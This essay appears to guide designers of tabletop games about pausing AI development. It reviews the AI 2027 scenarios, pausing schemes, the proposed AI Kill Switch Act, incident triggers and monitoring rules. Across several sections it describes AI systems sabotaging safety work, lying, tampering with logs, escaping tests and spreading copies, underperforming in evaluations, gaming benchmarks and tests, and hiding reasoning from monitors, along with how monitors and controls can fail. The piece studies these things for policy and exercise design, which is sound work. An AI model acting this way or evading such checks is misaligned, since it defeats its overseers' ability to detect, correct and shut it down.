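Two games can only suggest an explanation. If humans win half of all games whichever government is determined to stop, a win in the American game and a loss in the Chinese one would still happen a quarter of the time. The goals drawn for the AI may have mattered more than the politics, as may its powers of persuasion, which the participant suspected the exercises might exaggerate. The American game also assumed a government eager to stop, so it is not evidence that a real one would be. To test the bargaining explanation, a designer would have to repeat both versions with new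 players, changing only which government is determined to stop and keeping the AI's goals and the rulings the same. Starting some of the Chinese games two years earlier would show whether China lacked leverage or just time.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes what happens after each outcome of a similar decision. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, relies on Agent-4, an AI that does research better than any human and secretly works against its makers. In September 2027, an older AI called Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After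 a leak to the press, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. China falls further behind and offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause treaty, but the US declines because it is winning. In 2030, the AI, which by then runs most of the world, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

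In the slowdown ending, two people vote differently and the result is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain continues its research and at first keeps Agent-4 running, but it locks the shared memory through which half a million copies communicated, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in dozens of outside experts, who help question isolated copies of earlier versions about their research. The copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. The company's leaders are finally convinced by these lies to shut down Agent-4.

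Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research only 20-fold and is still misaligned. But people can read its reasoning, so they can see what is wrong with its goals and try many ways of training better ones. By January 2028, they have a successor with the right goals.

This ending succeeds partly because OpenBrain can make up the time it loses. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to sell OpenBrain most of the computing power of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times China's. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by 25% at first and later by 40%. Diplomats consider a joint pause with China, but neither government trusts the other enough. The ending is therefore a poor guide to a joint pause. The equivalent for company A would be to slow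 down and receive B's computers from its government.

A designer who turned the slowdown ending into a game would have to roll dice for many outcomes that are fixed in the story. Agent-4 must not resist or escape, and its isolated copies must fail to coordinate. The researchers must understand what they find and then invent a training method that works. OpenBrain's competitors must give up their computers without a legal fight, and China must not go to war. If each of these six outcomes has an 80% chance and they are independent, all six happen 26% of the time. At 60% each, the figure is 5%.

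*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar complaint without the arithmetic. Its author admires the scenario but considers the race ending the only realistic path and thinks the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". It also predicts worse information security and less concern for safety than the scenario does, which would make several of those rolls harder.

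### Closer rivals and an AI that resists

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the main assumptions. OpenBrain now has strong American competitors, and Agent-4 fights back.

| | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Later scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Closest rivals | A Chinese company, two months behind | Two US companies, one month behind, and a Chinese company, over six months behind |
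| What Agent-4 does | Lies, but stays where it is | Helps Chinese hackers steal it, then spreads copies around the world |
| Evidence before the shutdown | Isolated copies contradict one another | Ambiguous, because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs |
| Cost of the shutdown | The US loses its lead, then regains it | The US falls behind China, then narrowly recovers |
| Agreement to stop AI development | None | A treaty that initially shuts down about 90% of AI computing power |
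| Outcome | People survive, with a small group controlling the AI | People survive but lose three-quarters of the resources in space |

Close competition makes every company more reluctant to slow down, but in this scenario it also helps the US respond. Companies rush their models to market, and one model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, killing four patients. The deaths make the public and the government more willing to take the evidence against Agent-4 seriously. Another company has built a model, Elara-3, that turns out to have the right goals, so the US has a replacement when the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4.

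The order still comes too late to contain Agent-4. The AI posts its weights on public websites and offers its services to dozens of governments, claiming that the US shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it. In a race game, the player controlling the AI could make moves like these before the humans have voted.

The treaty comes after Iran attacks an American company's data centre and the AIs secretly agree to divide up the universe. Better verification is not ready, so inspectors begin with crude measures they can check by eye. They shut most data centres and cut the high-speed cables in the rest. Because only 13% of AI computing power had been serving outside users, the inspectors can preserve much of that service, but companies still restrict access and the economy suffers. By the end of 2028, a limit on the speed of AI progress has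 replaced the ban.

Closer rivals and a more resistant Agent-4 are not the only possible causes of this, because the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government more competent and the AIs more persuasive. A designer could separate these effects by changing one assumption at a time, though testing every combination of just these five would take 32 versions.

In a comment on the scenario, Kokotajlo conceded that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 meekly accepted its shutdown. He also found the new story's upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took them seriously because similar events happen quite often in the group's exercises.

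### Whether the authors built in the result

Some critics consider *AI 2027* advocacy. Readers choose between a good ending and a bad one, and the good one follows when the White House brings in outside oversight and concentrates computing power in one project. An official could easily take that as advice to do the same.

*AI 2027* includes an appendix headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Its authors wrote "We emphatically are not doing this" in a footnote about people who mix prediction and recommendation to make a prophecy come true, as quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange between a critic and a commenter. The AI Futures Project says the authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group's later plan, by contrast, is a recommendation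 and assumes that the government follows it.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of advocacy, but it weakens the slowdown ending as evidence. If that branch was written to show how things could go well, its success cannot show that slowing down works. Sincerely held assumptions can also be wrong. In the same exchange, the commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. The critic replied that his departure proved at least one serious disagreement with the company, but did not show that the scenario's other assumptions came from outside it.

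The tabletop exercises don't independently support the scenario's timeline either. About 25 of them informed the scenario, and later ones start in the scenario's version of 2027 and advance AI at the same pace. If superintelligence arrives on schedule in these later games, it does so because the designers set that schedule.

The later scenario's main author acknowledged that an ending can depend on its writer. After running into problems with two other endings, the author returned to a treaty enforced by a new AI, an idea borrowed from *AI 2027*. The author could not tell whether the resemblance reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination. The story follows the branch in which the treaty holds, largely because that branch was easier to model.

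A game's designer can measure this influence directly. Before play begins, two facilitators who disagree about AI risk each write down their own numbers for the important rulings, such as how often three months of testing would expose a misaligned model. One of them runs the game and records every move and roll, and afterwards they rework the rulings using the other's numbers. If A's pause succeeds with one set and fails with the other, the result depended on whose numbers were used. The comparison is reliable only up to the first ruling that changes, because the players would then have faced a different situation and might have chosen different moves. To see what would happen next, the designer needs a new group to continue the game from that point.

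## Writing the pause order

Facilitators who disagree about what a pause achieves may simply be picturing different pauses. The designer can prevent that by writing out the order in full before play begins. For company A, whose agents have disrupted ambulance dispatch in two cities, the players' order card could look like this:

| Choice | Company A's order |
|---|---|
| What stops | All use of the suspect model, and all training of its successor and of similar models |
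| Who must stop | Company A, and the cloud companies that run its models |
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| How long it lasts | 30 days, unless the Secretary renews it |
| Exceptions | Isolated copies for safety tests; an older model for ambulance dispatch |
| What A must preserve | Model weights, activity logs and the latest saved state of the training run |

If the order named only the successor, A could move the idle chips to another model and lose little time. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore extends a pause to similar models. It lists architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity but does not choose one, so the designer has to. One workable rule would count as similar any model that A builds from the suspect model's weights or trains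 with at least half as much computing power as the suspect model. Alaga and Schuett also want developers to stop publishing related research, so that nobody else can use it to build the same capabilities, but they were less sure that the research itself should stop.

The exception for safety tests could let A carry on much as before, because some safety methods, such as training on people's ratings, also make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest restricting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, and capping the capability gains allowed from that work.

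The last line of the card makes the pause reversible. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so A can resume from the last save and lose only the work done since then. Deciding whether to delete the suspect model's weights is harder. Deleting them would prevent their theft, but A's engineers would have nothing left to test and might never learn why the agents deleted their logs.

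Because the pause order expires after 30 days, the players must decide each month whether to renew it, using whatever evidence has arrived. With each renewal, company A loses another third of its original lead over company B.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that started the pause.

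The scheme comes in four versions, which leave the developers progressively less choice:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that all the developers hire | The auditor |
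| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least, because a single developer that carried on might cause severe harm. They thought the version with a mutual auditor was close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, and that the law should eventually require pausing. They acknowledged that these were judgements of plausibility, because nobody had tried such a scheme.

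Players could exploit weaknesses in each version. An agreement among competitors to stop work may violate US or European competition law, so A's lawyers could block it. An auditor who notifies each company separately may avoid that problem. A company can also break its contract and pay the penalty.

Alaga and Schuett worry that a trailing company might trigger a pause to catch up. In the test case, this would work only if B cheated or its models did not count as similar, because B would still be three months behind after an honest joint pause. A leading company might also report a false danger to delay its rivals. Partly for this reason, they want tests that outsiders can scrutinise and channels for whistleblowers.

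### The AI Kill Switch Act

A designer who wants the government to give the order can start from the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to outsiders and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

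If A released its newest model in March, that model earned nothing the year before, so on a literal reading of the revenue test, the Act would not cover it until the following January at the earliest. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The designer needs to decide whether the Secretary has closed it.

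Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

They would also have to report a covered incident, meaning one of several kinds of dangerous behaviour outside structured testing, within 15 days of learning about it. That is slow for an emergency, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes tighter deadlines elsewhere. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In A's case, federal officials would probably hear from the two cities long before the company's report was due.

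Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto, and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must preserve the system's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then checks that it has, for example by audit or on-site inspection.

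A would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The dispute inside the department would therefore last at most a week, or about a thirteenth of A's lead over B. A would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting it, so the 30-day limit on A's card does not come from the bill.

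The penalties are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That $20 million is about 15 times the daily revenue from the system at a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, but only a fifth at a company whose system earns $100 million a day. Ignoring an order for three months would cost A at most $1.8 billion, which it might pay to stay ahead. Alaga and Schuett saw the same weakness in pausing contracts and suggested tying penalties to revenue. Under the bill, the government could also take A to court, so the facilitator should not let A treat the fine as the only consequence.

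The bill is not yet law, so players who may use only existing laws, as in Robot Insurgency, cannot invoke it. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

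They would have to improvise, as the government did in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after it learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu complained that officials had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

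An order's real scope can thus be much wider than its wording suggests. For every exception players write, the facilitator should ask whether the company can tell exempt users from the rest. A can probably identify a city's dispatch centre by its account, but it might not recognise a private ambulance firm that uses the model through another company's software.

### Whether the Act reaches a training run

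The four actions that companies must be able to take all concern a running system or its users, and none mentions training. The new section's heading would include the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the bill as a response to incidents in which a deployed model goes rogue. If the bill therefore covers only running systems, the Secretary could switch off A's suspect model, including the copies that A's own staff use, while A went on training the successor.

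The bill could arguably be read more broadly. An order "may include" the four actions, so other actions are possible. Lieu's office says the Secretary could order a slowdown, but throttling is not one of the four. It is in a separate list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. If the emergency power covers throttling, it isn't limited to the four actions, and the Secretary could argue that stopping the successor is a proportionate response to what its predecessor did.

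The separate list also includes changing the computing power allocated to a covered system, which sounds closer to training. But a half-trained successor may not have used $100 million of computing power yet, and it has no outside users or revenue, so a court could reasonably conclude that the Act doesn't cover it. A designer who wants players to be able to pause a successor's training should write that power into the order.

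Stopping inference would interrupt some training anyway. Without running the suspect model, A could not reward it for good outputs, and A's engineers would lose its help with the successor's code. But A could continue pre-training the successor on text.

The Secretary could not stop B's work under the Act either, unless B had an incident of its own, because an order can go only to the company whose system was involved in the incident. A joint pause at A and B would need another source of authority, such as a mutual auditor's contract with both companies.

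It is doubtful that the Act would have covered even the Hugging Face breach, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents were still in a test once they reached another company's systems. In a simulation, that argument would take time while the agents were still active.

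### From throttling to full shutdown

Players can choose from the bill's graduated measures. The drawbacks below are for a city whose ambulance dispatchers rely on the suspect model.

| Measure | What changes | Cost to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account or pattern of use | Only the suspected agents stop | None, unless A suspends the city by mistake |
| Throttle the system | The model answers more slowly or handles fewer requests | Delays, which grow if capacity falls below demand |
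| Disable a capability | For example, the model can advise dispatchers but not send ambulances | Dispatchers do more by hand |
| Switch to a backup or an earlier version | The city stops using the suspect model | More mistakes, and perhaps the same fault |
| Suspend the system | Nobody can use it for a time | Manual dispatch until service returns |
| Shut the system down | A turns off every copy that it controls | Manual dispatch until the city finds a replacement |

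Some companies can act more narrowly than this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs to work.

The mildest-sounding measure can do more harm than a stricter one. If the dispatch centre sends the model 100 requests an hour and A throttles the service to 80, then after six hours 120 requests are waiting, and a new one takes an hour and a half to get an answer. A caller with chest pains would be better off if the city had switched to its backup at the start. The table should therefore come with numbers, so that players can compare throttling with, for instance, suspending the system for everyone while moving dispatch centres to an older model.

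The bill does little to protect the city. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. Users get a notice if the company can provide one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that officials are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable, so preparing hospitals and power companies for a shutdown also makes a shutdown easier to order. A designer could test this by telling half of the groups that every city has rehearsed manual dispatch and the other half that none has.

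That framework also matches the response to the kind of incident. If agents from several companies are interacting too fast for people to intervene, a circuit-breaker should act automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. If an AI is working against its operators, officials should escalate deliberately and keep the restrictions in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The lowest of the three classes of measures includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, the middle one includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and the highest includes shutting down power supplies, at enormous cost. China's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI use four levels of incident severity.

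A's players don't know which kind of incident they have, so they could order a quick, limited stop that becomes harder to lift if evidence of misalignment emerges. OpenAI has adopted a similar default for its own agents. According to Axios, when a monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. Under such a rule, the activity stops if staff hesitate, whereas under the Kill Switch Act nothing stops until the Secretary has made a determination.

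### Copies on other people's machines

An agent on a customer's computer usually sends each step of its work to the developer's servers, so it stops when A stops inference there. But a stolen copy of the model's weights can run on any sufficiently powerful machine. A can revoke its passwords and cut off its accounts, but can't turn it off, even if ordered to.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Conventional defences such as firewalls may not be enough. Detection depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and the industry's published safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Among other steps, they recommended that developers prepare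 fast, flexible containment measures and rehearse their escalation procedures, and that governments track computing resources. Tracking matters for the pause order because officials can't send one to the owner of a data centre they don't know about.

A facilitator can represent the search for copies with a calculation. If there are 20 copies on outside machines and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 12% chance of finding them all (0.9²⁰). At 99% for each copy, the chance is 82%. Both figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a contained AI may have left dormant copies that restart when restrictions are lifted, so the facilitator should not tell the players whether any copies remain.

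Players who realise they cannot find every copy may propose much larger measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world.

One option is an electromagnetic pulse, which some Robot Insurgency players also suggested. Vermeer's version uses nuclear explosions in space. Each would deliver a pulse near full strength to only about 100,000 square kilometres below it, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, perhaps enough to protect the data centres inside. Damage to power grids could cripple people's response, and other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

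Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still very harmful. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers. If all 12 shut down their servers, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some. Even a successful shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet.

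The third option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this speculative, and such programs might also get out of control. None of the three options is likely to be reliable. Where officials can identify particular targets, Vermeer thinks more local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably be better.

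Chips that run only with valid authorisation would let officials reach copies on machines that A doesn't control. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed such chips in 2024, according to Axios. Versions of the technology exist, but manufacturers would have to harden them against tampering, and countries would have to agree to build them into all of the most advanced AI chips. Unless the scenario assumes that these chips are already in place, players need a second order form, addressed to cloud companies and data-centre owners. The facilitator can deduct game time for each owner the players have to find.

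## Setting the trigger

Company A's order card specifies what stops and who must stop it, but not what would justify signing the order. Before play begins, the designer has to choose a trigger, the observation or finding that starts the pause. Otherwise the players may spend the session arguing about whether the situation is bad enough to pause, as the officials in RAND Europe's exercises did. Existing rules and proposals use four kinds of trigger.

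| Trigger | Who sees it first | How late it comes | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | Victims, hospitals and police | After the damage | The developer blames a customer or a criminal |
| Misaligned behaviour | The developer's monitors | Minutes to months after the behaviour | The AI hides what it is doing, or staff dismiss the alarm |
| A capability threshold | The developer's testers | Often before any harm | The developer reads the threshold narrowly, or the AI underperforms in tests |
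| The speed of AI-driven research | The developer's managers | Early, though outsiders may get the figures months later | The developer relabels research as something else |

### The Kill Switch Act's "covered incident"

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. Congress, combines the first two kinds. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events would count:

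- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

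Suppose the disruption of ambulance dispatch has killed six people. That is too few to count as the second event unless the economic damage reaches $100 million. But A's engineers have also found that the agents deleted their activity logs, which appears to count as the third event, concealment. A's lawyers could reply that a log is a record, not a monitoring mechanism. Arguing that a criminal with a stolen account was responsible would help them less, because the third event, unlike the second and fourth, does not depend on anyone's intent.

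The fourth event has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could include a coding assistant that rewrites a customer's tests so that its own faulty program passes. The Secretary "may" act on an incident but does not have to, so the bill relies on the Secretary's judgement to screen out trivial cases. In a simulation, the player in this role therefore has wide discretion with very little guidance.

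The incident must also have happened already. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in its list of graduated measures. If A's testers found that the successor could take over a power grid, the Secretary could not use the emergency power until an incident had occurred.

### Incidents that begin in a test

None of the four events counts if it occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. The exclusion makes sense because a developer that had to report every deception it provoked might stop looking for deception. But it could also exclude most of the incidents that have worried people in 2026.

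Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Meta disclosed a similar case, also caused by an outside tester's configuration error, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes by OpenAI's evaluation agents in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

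As with the Hugging Face breach, lawyers could argue about whether these were still tests once the models got out. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and an environment with an open internet connection is not really controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could still use that term to protect itself, and could even apply it to a trial with real customers.

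A designer can close the gap by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Anything that reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to the test would count. That wording would cover the Hugging Face breach and all four Claude incidents, while still letting a developer provoke deception freely in its own laboratory.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A trigger based on behaviour can take effect much faster than the Secretary can act, because the developer's own staff can apply it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out the company's 30-minute rule in full.

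In the first stage, small detectors called classifiers inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been violated, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, which then have another 30 minutes to conclusively rule out a violation or pause the activity.

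The rule covers reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) and evaluations that use tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended it to all inference with tools for Astra, a more capable model then in development. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

An hour would probably have been fast enough to limit the Hugging Face breach, which one critic of OpenAI said continued over a weekend. But the earlier monitoring did not cover every training run and evaluation that used tools. Even now, the first half-hour starts only when the system detects something. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, which took place in January 2026, until August. In the test case, B would have overtaken A long before A discovered it had a reason to pause.

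The rule stops a single activity, such as one training run, not the whole company. A designer who wants an alarm to start a wider pause has to say so, and should expect many more disputes about whether the alarm is false. The research team has a conflict of interest because it helps make the decision and its own work would stop. A facilitator can test the effect of this conflict by giving the researcher a deadline in the same week as the alarm.

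The AI can also interfere with monitoring. The investigators read the model's reasoning where they can, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. Monitoring internal activity as well gives staff another way to catch a model that lies.

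### How much confidence detection deserves

The best public test of a developer's confidence in its own monitoring comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

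METR's reviewers described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

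If a model is thought to be safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, developers will need a stronger reason to think the next model is safe. A pause that relies on monitoring depends on the monitors still working when that model arrives, and METR's reviewers were not willing to say that they would.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models may notice more often than it thinks that they are being tested, and that they may have stronger covert capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further, arguing that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

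A graded trigger may suit this uncertainty better than a single alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. At level 1 of its warning scale, researchers have seen these only in controlled settings. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

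A could attach closer monitoring to level 2, a stop to the successor's training to level 3 and a full pause to level 4. Its own case is hard to place, because two cities do not count as widespread, but people have died and the agents may have concealed what they did. The designer should decide in advance whether one feature of level 4 is enough or all of them must be present.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

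A capability threshold can start a pause before a model has misbehaved. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels of risk, High and Critical. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

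After the Hugging Face breach, several safety advocates told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have crossed this line. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the policy supported the advocates, but pointed out that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels". The flaws the models exploited may not have included the most severe kind.

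In February 2026, critics said that OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that, as worded, the requirement applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. That condition may have had good technical reasons behind it, but each extra condition gives a company another way to argue that a requirement doesn't apply.

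On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. "Cannot rule out" is a much more cautious trigger than "has shown". If A's testers think there is a 30% chance that the successor has a dangerous capability, the first wording triggers a pause but the second doesn't. A designer could give each wording to a different group and keep everything else the same.

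Neither wording covers the model's goals. A highly capable model might be perfectly obedient, and A's suspect model might be misaligned even if it couldn't break into a well-defended system. In an exercise about misaligned AI, a capability threshold works best as a reason to require stronger evidence about the model's behaviour before work continues.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more general measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then

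L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^L

where L is called the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower is better.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so a designer who wants to use the proposal has to decide all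 three.

Perplexity is useful as a trigger because developers can measure it during pre-training, so a run could stop before the model is finished. It also reflects improvements in method, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity was the right metric but, for this reason, considered it much better than computing power alone.

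Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, because loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. He adds that such a limit would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

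Suppose the limit is a perplexity of 8 and A's successor reaches 8.1. A could stop pre-training there and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning. The successor would get better at research and at operating computers without crossing the limit. This may be worse than having no limit if rewarding a model for results is also what teaches it to cheat.

The same model has a lower perplexity on simple prose than on difficult code, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexity figures are not directly comparable. An auditor would need to test every model on the same hidden text and measure the loss per character. Even then, the model with the better score is not always more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, a model that predicts some text confidently and correctly must also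 have a very low perplexity on other text that it gets wrong.

For A, the main limitation is that two models could predict text equally well and have opposite goals, so the players cannot use perplexity to judge whether to worry about the agents in the two cities.

### The speed of AI-driven research

If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a dangerous model could appear sooner than planned. Some developers therefore watch how much AI speeds up their research. In the race game, a progress multiplier could represent this speedup, with a pause starting when any company's multiplier reaches three.

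Only the companies have the data to calculate it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

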